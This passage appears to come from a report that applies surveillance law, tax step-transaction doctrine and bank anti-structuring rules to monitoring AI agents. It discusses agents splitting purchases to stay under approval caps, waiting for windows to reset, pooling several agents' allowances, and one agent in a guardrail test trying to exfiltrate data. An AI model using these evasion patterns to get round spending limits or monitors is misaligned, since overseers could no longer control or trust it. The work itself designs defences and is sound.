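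Combining different kinds of surveillance raises a similar difficulty. Six days of GPS tracking, three days of phone records and one day of watching in person might count as ten days or as six. If state officers track a suspect for five days and federal officers then do so for another five, neither team has reached a seven-day limit, but the suspect has been under surveillance for ten days. Kerr noted that the two teams may not know about each other.

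His last group of questions concerned the remedy. If the limit is seven days and the police track someone for ten, a court could exclude all the evidence or only what came from the last three days. Excluding evidence from the second day is especially awkward, because collecting it was lawful at the time. The server purchase raises the same question. The first order broke no rule when the agent placed it, and the company must decide whether to cancel it along with the second.

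Kerr also doubted that courts could punish officers for breaking a rule that nobody had set in advance. Courts can still admit evidence if the police acted in good faith. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* recounts that Carpenter lost on that ground after winning in the Supreme Court. A company can avoid this problem by putting its grouping rule in the agent's instructions, for example that related orders count together toward a spending limit. Without that rule, an agent told that it may spend $5,000 per order has a fair excuse for placing six orders.

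Defenders of the theory often replied that judges are used to vague standards. Kerr quotes one group of scholars who wrote that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges". Some proposals were more detailed. Slobogin's *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society* (2012) drafted a model statute with different requirements for different kinds and lengths of surveillance, using limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Kerr replied that this was a proposed statute, and that even Slobogin had declined to say how the theory applies under the Constitution. Alito had written in *Jones* that a legislature is well placed to draw detailed lines. A company setting limits for its own agents is in a similar position to a legislature.

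Rosenzweig (2017), in *In Defense of the Mosaic Theory*, took Kerr's questions one by one. He proposed that the limit on duration should depend on what analysts can learn from the data, and should change as their methods improve. In his view, one day of location data has little predictive value, but two or three months are enough to identify a home or an office with high accuracy. He would count any method that can support long surveillance, but only when the police use it that way. He found the hardest question to be which data to group together, and tentatively proposed combining data from every source if the intent is to build one large picture.

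Rosenzweig's treatment of *Carpenter* shows how much depends on grouping the facts correctly. He thought Carpenter should lose because he took the case to be about lists of phones near the robbed stores, which show only who was nearby. He added that three months of Carpenter's own location records would have been a different matter. The government had obtained records of Carpenter's movements spanning 127 days, so by Rosenzweig's test Carpenter should have won.

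Alito had suggested a simpler approach, in which police who don't know whether they are near the limit can always ask for a warrant. An agent can likewise ask for approval when it is unsure whether an order belongs with earlier ones. This works only if the agent, or something watching it, notices that the orders might belong together.

### Chatrie and the free allowance

Kerr himself recommended against counting actions together. He argued that if a new technology threatens privacy, courts should rule that any police use of it is a search, however brief. The Supreme Court came close to this rule for phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026.

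The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been nearby. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including movements outside that radius. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

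Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data is too little to count as a search. She reasoned that a short period can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that officers can pick the hours that interest them from a record of everything. The data was also more detailed than in Carpenter, with a reading about every two minutes that placed a phone within roughly 20 metres. More broadly, she reasoned that the Court had never treated Fourth Amendment protection as starting only once an intrusion goes too far. For example, an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

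A sixth justice agreed with the result but would have based it on property law. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Brett Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion, although he had shared Sentelle's concern about adding up surveillance when he was an appeals judge in 2010. The two positions are consistent because the *Chatrie* majority does not add anything up. Aggregation still matters to its reasoning, since the Court protected two hours of data partly because the police could have chosen any two hours from a complete history. The Court considered how much data the police could reach, regardless of how much they took.

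A company can apply the same idea to an agent's access to data. If an agent can query a database of every customer's medical claims, the company could count the records it reads and raise an alarm at some number, or it could require approval for every query. The second rule needs no window or threshold, and the agent gains nothing by splitting its queries.

Requiring approval for every order would stop anyone from splitting a purchase to avoid approval, but the company would lose most of the benefit of a purchasing agent. Tokson's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026) makes much the same objection about the law. It welcomes the ruling and agrees that duration should not matter when police search a record of the past, but argues that the Court went too far in criticising any reliance on duration. A police officer may photograph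 a house from the pavement. Filming the house for months with a camera hidden on a utility pole may be a serious intrusion, although each moment of the film resembles the lawful photograph. A court that refuses to consider duration must either forbid the photograph or allow the months of filming.

Small purchases are like the photograph. Each is harmless and the company wants the agent to make them, so only the total, or the purpose behind it, can distinguish an ordinary month from one large purchase split into small ones. A company therefore has to group and count such actions, and to answer the questions the Court avoided.

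### Windows that reset and limits that double

In footnote 9 of *Chatrie*, the Court listed some of these questions as reasons not to have an allowance. It asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could obtain six hours of data ending at noon and another six hours beginning at 12:30. The officer would then have data for 12 of 12.5 hours, from two requests that each met the limit. The Court also asked whether the allowance would double if federal and state police were both investigating.

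The first problem comes partly from using a window that resets on a fixed date. If a company caps related orders at $5,000 per calendar month, an agent could spend $5,000 on 31 January and another $5,000 on 1 February. A rolling window, which looks back 30 days from each new order, would put both in the same total.

A rolling window only delays a patient buyer. If a purchase costs T and the cap is L per window of length W, the buyer needs at least N = ⌈T/L⌉ orders and has to wait (N − 1) × W between the first and the last. Under a $5,000 cap with a 30-day window, the $24,000 of servers would take at least five orders and about 120 days. A team that needs its servers this month would probably ask for approval instead, but a four-month delay may not matter for an agent copying confidential files a few at a time.

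Kerr's half-life suggests another design, in which old actions fade gradually and never drop out all at once. With a half-life of 30 days, a $4,000 order would count as $2,000 after 30 days and $1,000 after 60. Suppose an agent places a $4,000 order every 60 days and the alarm sounds above $5,000:

| Day | New order | What remains of earlier orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
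| 60 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 120 | $4,000 | $1,250 | $5,250 |

The third order triggers an alarm, which would never happen with a 30-day rolling window. But an honest buyer with a separate need every two months would also trigger it. Counting orders over a longer period detects purchases that are split up more slowly, but also flags more unrelated purchases.

No choice of window solves the second problem in the footnote. If two purchasing agents each have a $5,000 allowance, a team that uses both can spend $10,000 on one need. The five service agents in Ma and colleagues' simulation overspent this way, and the company could have found the overspending by grouping payments by the customer who received them. In answering Kerr, Rosenzweig similarly considers the picture the data builds up, regardless of who collected it. The equivalent for purchases is to group orders by the need they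 serve, whichever agent places them. Under a narrower written rule, US banks combine cash transactions by or for the same person on the same business day.

The comparison between police and agents has limits. These cases restrict people who watch others, and the harm is that the government learns about someone's life. No court can directly measure how much the police learned, so days of tracking serve as a rough substitute. This is why Kerr could ask whether a suspect who rarely drives should reach the limit later than one who drives for hours a day. A company adding up an agent's purchases knows the actual total. When the forbidden outcome is a leak, the company's position is more like a court's, because the number of files an agent has read is a poor measure of how much those files reveal together.

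A company also has more freedom than a court. Kerr feared that by the time judges had settled the rules for one technology, the police would be using another, but a company can change its window as soon as it finds that an agent has been waiting for it to reset. The cases also don't suggest that an agent has a right to keep its actions from its monitor. But the people whose messages and requests appear in the agent's records have an interest in privacy, and long records held in one place are what troubled the judges in *Maynard* and *Carpenter*.

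### When anything could complete the picture

The US government used the mosaic theory to keep secrets before anyone used it to challenge government actions. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages by US intelligence agencies. The government refused even to confirm whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. The D.C. Circuit accepted this refusal, reasoning that foreign analysts can work out how an intelligence operation functions by piecing together thousands of seemingly innocuous details.

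The Supreme Court took a similar view in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned a request for the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of research into controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the institutions' names as well as the researchers', because an observer might use the institutions to identify the researchers. In *Maynard*, the D.C. Circuit quoted a line from *Sims* about details that look trivial to the uninformed, and remarked that the government often relied on the mosaic theory in national security cases. In Jones's case, however, the government argued that a month of movements was no more private than a single trip.

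The same idea appears in the rules for classifying documents, where it is called classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items only if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

In a 2005 article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen criticised how agencies and courts had used the theory. Almost any item could be the missing piece of some mosaic, so an agency that wants to withhold a document only has to suggest that an enemy may hold the other pieces. A court has no good way to disprove this. If judges accept such claims without asking for details, the theory can justify withholding everything.

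An aggregate monitor can go wrong in the same way. Any database read could be the first half of a leak, and any small order could be part of a large one. A language model asked whether an action might contribute to something forbidden can nearly always generate a scenario in which it does. A monitor that flagged actions on this basis would have a recall and a false positive rate both close to 100 percent.

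A company could adapt the conditions in the 2009 order by requiring each alarm to name the forbidden outcome, list the actions that produce it, and state what they achieve together that none achieves alone. For the servers, the alarm would list six orders and describe a $24,000 purchase that no manager approved. A manager could check that against the orders and the team's request, but couldn't check an alarm that reports only that an order could be part of a larger plan.

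### Steps of a single transaction

Tax law groups actions differently. People sometimes split a deal into separately taxed steps to pay less tax. Under the step-transaction doctrine, US courts can treat formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. They have developed three tests for when to do this, which give different results for the six server orders.

| Test | Question about the first order | If the team asked for all the servers on the first day | If six requests arrived separately |
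|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Was the buyer already legally bound to place the others? | Separate orders, unless a contract covered all six | Separate orders |
| End result | Did the buyer already intend to reach the combined result by these steps? | One purchase | Separate orders |
| Mutual interdependence | Would it have been pointless without the others? | One purchase if the servers work only as a set, otherwise separate orders | Usually separate orders |

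The binding-commitment test is the easiest to apply, because a contract either exists or doesn't, but it is also the easiest to avoid. The Supreme Court used it in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), where a telephone company had distributed a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders in two lots, nearly two years apart. The shareholders wanted the lots treated as one distribution, which would have spared them tax. The Court refused because the company had not been bound to distribute the second lot when it distributed the first. A purchasing agent has no reason to sign a contract for all six orders in advance, so this test would miss nearly every split purchase.

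The end-result test is closest to the Army's rule on split purchases, which depends on whether the buyer knew the full requirement at the start. The test also handles a buyer who spreads orders out better than any time window does. If an agent received one request for $24,000 of servers and spread the orders over 120 days to stay below a cap, it still made one purchase under this test. But the test depends on intention, so a monitor would need the team's original message or the agent's written plan, if there is one.

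The mutual interdependence test requires no evidence of intent. If one order is for server cases, another for processors and a third for memory that fits only those processors, a reviewer can tell from the goods alone that the orders belong together. The test is weaker when each part is useful on its own. Six identical servers that each run their own software would count as six separate purchases, even if the team wanted all of them from the start. A monitor could apply this test using only the order log, and reserve the end-result test for cases where it can also read the request.

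## How banks detect sums split to stay under a limit

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report large cash transactions to the government, and some customers split their cash to avoid the report. Banks must therefore add up each customer's cash for the day, whatever the customer's reasons. They have had a written time window and threshold for doing this since 1987, while courts never settled on either for adding up police surveillance. A separate rule makes it a crime to split cash to avoid the report.

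### The reporting duty

A US bank has to report any deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000 in cash, even if it suspects nothing. Depositing that much cash is legal. The bank's report identifies the person who handled the cash and the person it was for, and goes into a database that federal, state and local investigators can search. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, runs the database. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, the Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972, and officials could not produce any document explaining the choice.

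The limit has never risen with prices, and the regulations still set it at $10,000 in August 2026. GAO calculated that if it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. An amendment, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (Loudermilk, 2026), would raise the limit to $30,000. A House committee sent the bill, *H. R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full House in March. In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that the Treasury might itself act on the limit (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

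The limit is lower in some places. Certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). A lower limit makes splitting a sum more work, but businesses also end up reporting many more ordinary customers.

### Adding up a day's cash

The Treasury added the aggregation rule in 1987 to deal with customers who split their cash. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online eCFR, requires a bank to combine one business day's cash transactions across all its US branches if it knows they were made by or for the same person. Cash paid in and cash taken out are totaled separately, and the bank must file a report if either total is above $10,000. Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches therefore require a report, but a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal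 don't. Weekend deposits count toward the next business day.

The rule applies regardless of purpose, so a restaurant that deposits its lunch and dinner takings separately triggers the same report as a customer who is trying to hide something.

Banks have to total cash both by the person who hands it over and by the person who owns it. Otherwise, a courier could carry cash for several account holders, or an account holder could send several couriers, without the full amount appearing in any total. Many of the banks and industry groups that GAO interviewed found it hard to total cash by courier. When a stranger deposits $4,000 into a customer's account, the teller can't know whether the same person will make another deposit at a different branch that afternoon. Some banks therefore record the identity of everyone who deposits cash. One bank does so starting at $500, and three large banks record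 nothing about people who deposit less than $10,000. Two banks suggested totaling cash by owner only.

It can also be unclear whether several businesses' transactions are on behalf of one person. FinCEN said this depends on all the facts in a ruling about a man with three separately incorporated businesses, who paid the staff of all three from one account. Sharing an account in this way suggests that the businesses are not really independent, so their cash may need to be added together.

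The rule applies only if the bank knows that the transactions belong together, and a large bank's knowledge is spread over thousands of employees. In the best-known case on this, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash from a Boston branch on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, each time by handing a teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted the bank of failing to report the withdrawals at the time. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second knew another part, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and should not escape the law by dividing their knowledge too.

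In that case a single teller saw all the cheques for each withdrawal, so it was mainly knowledge of the law that was divided among employees. The reasoning extends easily to facts about transactions. The casino version of the rule, given in FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation*, explicitly treats a casino as knowing what it could learn by examining its own books, logs and computer records.

Using employees' combined knowledge to prove guilt is more controversial. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar jury instruction in a fraud case against a government contractor, because it could have led jurors to find that the company acted knowingly even if no single employee had. A company that deploys purchasing agents may likewise hold the order amounts in its payment system and the team's original request in its chat system. Together these records show that the six server orders met one need,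 but not that any one agent knew it was avoiding a limit.

### Proving that someone avoided the report on purpose

Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code bans structuring, and eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* repeats the ban. The definition of structuring is much wider than the aggregation rule. FinCEN (2025) explained in guidance issued jointly with the banking regulators that it covers cash "in any amount", on one or more days, at one or more banks. A person who deposits $3,000 a week at each of several banks can be guilty even if no bank had to file a report. But a shop that deposits $9,500 every evening because it took $9,500 that day has done nothing illegal.

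Prosecutors must therefore prove what the person was thinking. According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), they must show that the person split the transactions, knew that banks have to report cash above $10,000, and intended to avoid that report.

In 1994, the Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove a defendant knew that structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a report, was a crime, because the law punished only people who broke it "willfully". Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 of it in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. Congress removed the requirement for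 structuring later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

Banks don't have to decide whether a customer is guilty. If transactions come to at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that someone arranged them to avoid a report, it files a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days. The consequences for a customer grow more serious as the evidence of purpose gets stronger:

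| Consequence | What the bank or government must show about purpose |
|---|---|
| Cash report | Nothing |
| Suspicious activity report | Reason to suspect an attempt to avoid the cash report |
| Seizure of the money under a warrant | Probable cause to believe that structuring took place |
| Permanent loss of the money in a civil case | More likely than not that the person intended to avoid the report |
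| Criminal conviction | Proof of that intention beyond reasonable doubt |

### From a list of deposits to an alarm

Suppose a bank receives these cash deposits in one week:

| Day | Depositor | Account | Branch | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana, owner | Café | North | $6,000 |
| Monday | Ben, employee | Café | South | $5,500 |
| Tuesday | Carla | Carla | North | $9,500 |
| Wednesday | Carla | Carla | South | $9,400 |
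| Thursday | Carla | Carla | North | $9,600 |
| Friday | Dev | Dev | North | $4,000 |
| Friday | Ed | Ed | South | $4,000 |
| Friday | Fay | Fay | West | $4,000 |

On Friday evening, Dev, Ed and Fay each transfer $3,900 to Gus's account. No single deposit exceeds $10,000, so checking each deposit separately would flag nothing. The table shows what the aggregation rule and three other methods would flag. The thresholds for those three are examples, since each bank chooses its own.

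| Method | Café | Carla | Dev, Ed and Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule: more than $10,000 for one person in a business day | Flagged ($11,500) | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Rolling total: more than $20,000 into one account in five business days | Not flagged | Flagged ($28,500) | Not flagged |
| Near-limit count: three deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in five business days | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
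| Network rule: three accounts receive cash and pass most of it to the same account within a day | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged ($11,700 to Gus) |

The aggregation rule covers only the café, which perhaps has the most ordinary explanation of the three. If the bank learned that Dev, Ed and Fay were depositing money for Gus, the rule would also cover their $12,000.

Carla avoids the aggregation rule because its window resets every business day. A rolling total would catch her because it carries over from one day to the next. It also works when the deposits are well below the limit. If Carla had paid in $6,000 on each of the five days, the near-limit count would find nothing, but her total would pass $20,000 on the fourth day. But a rolling total also flags busy shops, so banks usually need to estimate what is normal for a customer, for example from the takings of similar businesses or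 the customer's own deposits a year earlier.

A more careful version of the near-limit count looks for bunching, an excess of transactions just below the limit compared with nearby amounts. Suppose that over two years a customer made 11 deposits between $7,000 and $8,000, 13 between $8,000 and $9,000, 31 between $9,000 and $10,000, and 2 between $10,000 and $11,000. If the limit had no effect, the $9,000 band should hold about 12 deposits, like the two bands below it. If deposits arrived independently at that rate, the chance of 31 or more would be about 3 in a million. The nearly empty band above the limit also suggests that the customer was keeping deposits below it.

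Such a result rules out coincidence but doesn't show why the customer prefers amounts below $10,000. A business whose insurance covers at most $10,000 of cash in transit would produce the same bunching. In the Colombian study of public purchasing, splitting explained little of the bunching below the legal cutoff.

The near-limit count can also miss customers who split their cash carelessly. TIGTA examined documents that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used to justify seizing money in 235 structuring cases. The investigators listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89 percent of cases, and transactions on consecutive days in 86 percent. But in 64 percent they also listed several transactions on the same day, and in 37 percent the bank had already added up such transactions and filed a cash report, generally without the customer realising. Because investigators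 had already picked out these cases, the figures don't show what share of all customers with such patterns are structuring.

In 40 percent of the documents, investigators cited interviews with bank employees. A single incident that an employee remembers can show intent more clearly than months of deposits. For example, a teller might recall that a customer took back some of the cash on hearing that the deposit would need a report.

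### Money spread over many accounts

To find Gus, the bank has to look at payments between accounts as well as deposits. Network methods treat each account as a point and each payment as an arrow. Money laundering tends to produce certain shapes: many accounts paying into one, one paying out to many, or money fanning out from one account and coming together again in another. The simplest detectors search for these shapes directly, with limits on the amounts and the time between payments.

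A graph neural network learns the shapes from labelled examples. It starts with information about each account and payment. In each round, it combines every account's information with that of the accounts connected to it. After two rounds, the information at Gus's account can reflect the cash that reached Dev, Ed and Fay. Standard networks of this kind have trouble telling whether three payments came from one sender or three, and many follow payments in only one direction.

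*Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues, 2024) fixes these weaknesses and tests the result on artificial bank data from IBM, in which about one transaction in 1,000 was part of a laundering scheme. On the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real), a standard network scored about 0.29 and its improved version about 0.57. A detector whose precision and recall are both 0.57 misses 43 percent of the laundering, and 43 percent of its alarms are false. On a second dataset, where laundering was about half as common, none of the paper's models reached an F1 score of 0.4.

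Detecting laundering is harder for real banks than in artificial data, where every laundering transaction is correctly labelled. A bank can label only the cases that somebody caught, and it sees only its own customers' accounts. If Dev, Ed and Fay used three other banks, Gus's bank would see their transfers to him but not the cash deposits that made those transfers suspicious.

### What happens to the reports

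US financial institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search system to look at about 5.4 percent of the 167 million cash reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. The committee cited a 2018 banking industry study in which about 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement.

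These numbers don't measure false alarms, because a cash report is not an accusation and an unopened suspicious activity report may well describe a real crime. Investigators mostly use the database to look up people they already suspect. GAO estimated that 96 percent of the agencies with direct access had used cash reports in the previous three years. In fiscal 2025, the main suspects in nearly 67 percent of the IRS's criminal investigations had cash reports associated with them, but only 11.7 percent of its investigations began with any report under the Bank Secrecy Act.

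Cash reports may also help indirectly. Many of the officials GAO interviewed believed that criminals who try to avoid one are easier to catch, because splitting the money creates a suspicious pattern. Financial institutions filed more than 575,000 reports in fiscal 2023 about apparent attempts to avoid the $10,000 limit. There is no official count of how many of those customers were actually structuring.

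Banks have good reasons to report too much, because a regulator may punish them for a missing report, while a needless one does them little harm. They are allowed to exempt some low-risk businesses from cash reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that documenting an exemption took more work and carried more risk than filing the reports.

In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that they don't have to file a suspicious activity report on transactions near $10,000 unless they have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. FinCEN also clarified that banks don't have to record why they decided not to file, or separately review every customer they have reported. In announcing the guidance, FinCEN (2025) said the Treasury aimed to "de-prioritize low-value activity". In April 2026, FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed a rule that would have banks concentrate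 on higher-risk customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The rule would not change the $10,000 limit.

### When investigators acted on the pattern

The 2017 audit shows what can happen when the authorities punish people because their transactions fit a pattern. The IRS's criminal investigators had been seizing bank accounts on suspicion of structuring, often without charging the owner with a crime. TIGTA reviewed a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and could determine the source of the money in 278. It found no evidence in 252 of these (91 percent) that the money came from crime or was connected with other illegal activity. Most of the owners were cash-heavy businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

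Investigators had established tax offences in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Even counting the tax cases, investigators found an offence other than structuring in only 47 of the 278 investigations, about 17 percent.

The investigators usually seized the money before speaking to the owner. Of 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, 210 took place after the seizure. The judges who approved the warrants had therefore seen a list of transactions but had rarely heard the owner's explanation. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation that investigators could often have checked, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could carry. TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation in 43 of those cases. Other owners said that they wanted to avoid paperwork or that someone at the bank had advised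 them to stay under $10,000.

In the IRS's defense, structuring is illegal wherever the money comes from, and TIGTA's own figures suggest that the pattern of deposits often identified it correctly. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62 percent, the owner knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted to staying below that amount on purpose. Some had innocent motives, but the admissions make it hard to say that most of the alarms were wrong. The investigators were fairly good at finding people who avoided the report but poor at finding the criminals it was meant to expose, even though their own manual gave disrupting criminal enterprises as the purpose of seizures.

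The government could also keep money seized from a lawful business comparatively easily. Some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement. Only one owner among the 252 took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

In October 2014, just before the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS stopped pursuing lawfully earned money except in special circumstances. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy the following March. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. In 2019 Congress wrote the main restriction into law. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from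 an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime, and an owner can ask for a prompt court hearing.

### Caps and blame for agents

A company that deploys a purchasing agent can likewise check whether related orders total more than $5,000 without deciding whether the agent split them on purpose. If the total is over that limit, the monitor can hold the next order for a manager to review. Spending budgets for agents work this way. An unnecessary hold takes a few minutes of a manager's time and delays an order.

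A reviewer needs more evidence to decide that the agent is at fault, and can use the elements of structuring as a guide to what to look for. The order log can show that the agent divided a purchase, and the agent's instructions can show that it knew the limit. To establish that it divided the purchase because of the limit, the reviewer needs the team's request, the agent's reasoning at the time, or a comparison with how the agent orders when no limit applies. The agent may have had an innocent reason that the log doesn't show, such as a vendor that sells at most one server per order.

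Whether to retrain the agent also depends on why it placed the six orders, even though retraining isn't meant as a punishment. If the orders came from six separate requests and the company trains the agent to treat them as misconduct, the agent may learn to refuse ordinary repeat orders. If the agent did evade the limit, raising the limit or speeding up approvals would remove its reason for doing so in this case, but wouldn't correct its willingness to get around a rule.

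The audit also suggests an order in which a company could act. The IRS seized the money first because owners might otherwise have moved it. A company has the same reason to hold a suspicious order immediately, but it can release the order an hour later if the explanation is good. It can wait to suspend the agent or discipline an employee until someone has read the request and checked the explanation.

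A company has one advantage over a bank because it can keep the instructions an agent received and any reasoning the agent wrote down, while a bank teller sees the cash and perhaps the customer's reaction. In *FinVault*'s split-remittance scenario, for instance, the attacker's request included the reason for dividing the transfer.

The comparison with banks is weaker when the harm isn't financial. Every dollar counts the same, so a bank can add up deposits from different branches and know what the total means. The number of files an agent has read is only a rough measure of harm, as the number of days of tracking was in the surveillance cases. A company could give sensitive files more weight, but each file's weight would depend on which others the agent had already read and on who receives the emails.

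## Rules that take an agent's past actions into account

A company can forbid a harmful combination of actions while still permitting each action on its own, by making what an agent may do depend on what it has already done. For example, a rule could bar an agent from emailing anyone outside the company once it has read customer records.

### The Chinese Wall

Security researchers wrote rules of this kind long before there were AI agents. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), by David Brewer and Michael Nash, sets out the best-known one, for analysts at a financial firm whose clients compete with each other. The policy sorts the firm's files by client and the clients into groups of competitors. A new analyst may choose any bank and open its files. After that, the analyst may not open any other bank's files, but may still open those of one oil company. Two analysts with the same job can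 therefore have different permissions, depending on which files they have already opened.

The policy also covers leaks that involve two people. Suppose one analyst works on Bank A and Oil Company A, and a colleague works on Bank A and Oil Company B. If the first analyst copies notes about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, the colleague can read them there without either analyst opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore barred analysts from writing to one client's files if they can read another client's confidential ones. This rule prevents the leak but is very restrictive, since an analyst who has read two clients' files can no longer write to either.

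### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it before a forbidden step. He proved that every such rule is a safety property, which means each violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing the program does later can undo it. One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

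Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, tested a similar rule in a simulated company with an internal network and a connection to the public internet. They told an agent running on Kimi K2.5 to get confidential data out. Early in the run, the agent switched to the public network, which the rules allowed. It later switched back to the internal network and read the confidential database. From then on, the monitor blocked it from switching to the public network, and after twelve rounds the agent gave up, calling its position a "catch-22". This single run illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how reliable it is.

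Rules that require something to happen eventually are not safety properties. If an agent must close every file it opens, no single step breaks the rule, because the agent could still close the file later. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) handles this by checking some rules before each tool call and the others after the run is over. Adding a deadline, such as an hour, at least lets a monitor detect the violation when it happens.

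Schneider's result also excludes rules about what a program would have done in other circumstances. A ban on splitting purchases to avoid the approval limit can be such a rule, since whether an agent broke it may depend on how the agent would have ordered with no limit. A rule about the total of the purchases depends only on the recorded orders.

### A general definition and a risk budget

Kaptein and colleagues propose a definition that covers single-action checks as well as rules about the past. They define a policy as a function:

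π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the record of its steps so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. An ordinary permission list uses only A and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. A rule against emailing people outside the company after reading customer records also uses P.

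A Chinese Wall between agents also needs Σ. In the paper's example, a financial firm's advisory agent has seen data on a pending deal and delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may leave the advisory agent with information from both sides of the wall, even though neither agent alone broke a rule. Only a monitor with a record of what both agents have accessed can prevent this.

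For most rules, the monitor can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole history before every action. These might include the sensitivity of the most confidential file the agent has read and whether a manager has approved the task. Kaptein and colleagues also require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same record can reproduce each decision.

When several policies apply, the paper combines their probabilities into one score:

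v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₖ)

Ten policies that each return 5 percent give a combined score of about 40 percent. An action can therefore be blocked even if no single policy would have blocked it, which Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem. The formula is also exact only if the policies fail independently. Two policies that react to the same email would count much of the same risk twice.

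The company then sets a risk budget, B, for its whole fleet of agents. It tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below B. If B is 0.1 and 50 tasks are under way, the average score can be at most 0.2 percent. Doubling the number of tasks halves that limit. The paper doesn't specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

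As written, the budget counts only the score at the last step of each task, so it misses higher scores from earlier steps. Suppose an outside email scores 0.6 and the monitor lets it through. If the agent then finishes the task by saving a note, which scores 0, the task adds nothing to the fleet's total. A company could fix this by counting the highest score from each task instead.

The paper reports no experiments. The implementation it describes treats the scores as severity ratings, because turning them into reliable probabilities would take many records in which people have labelled the violations. Until such records exist, a budget of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any known number of violations.

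### Systems that enforce rules about order

Several groups have built or tested working systems. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which checks a tool call while the model is generating it and makes the model retry if the call would break a rule. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task, based only on the user's request and the tool descriptions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses MonPoly, an existing program that checks records against formulas about time and order.

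| System | A rule it can express | Who writes the rules | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C | Confirm the customer's identity before opening an order | Developers | As the model generates each call |
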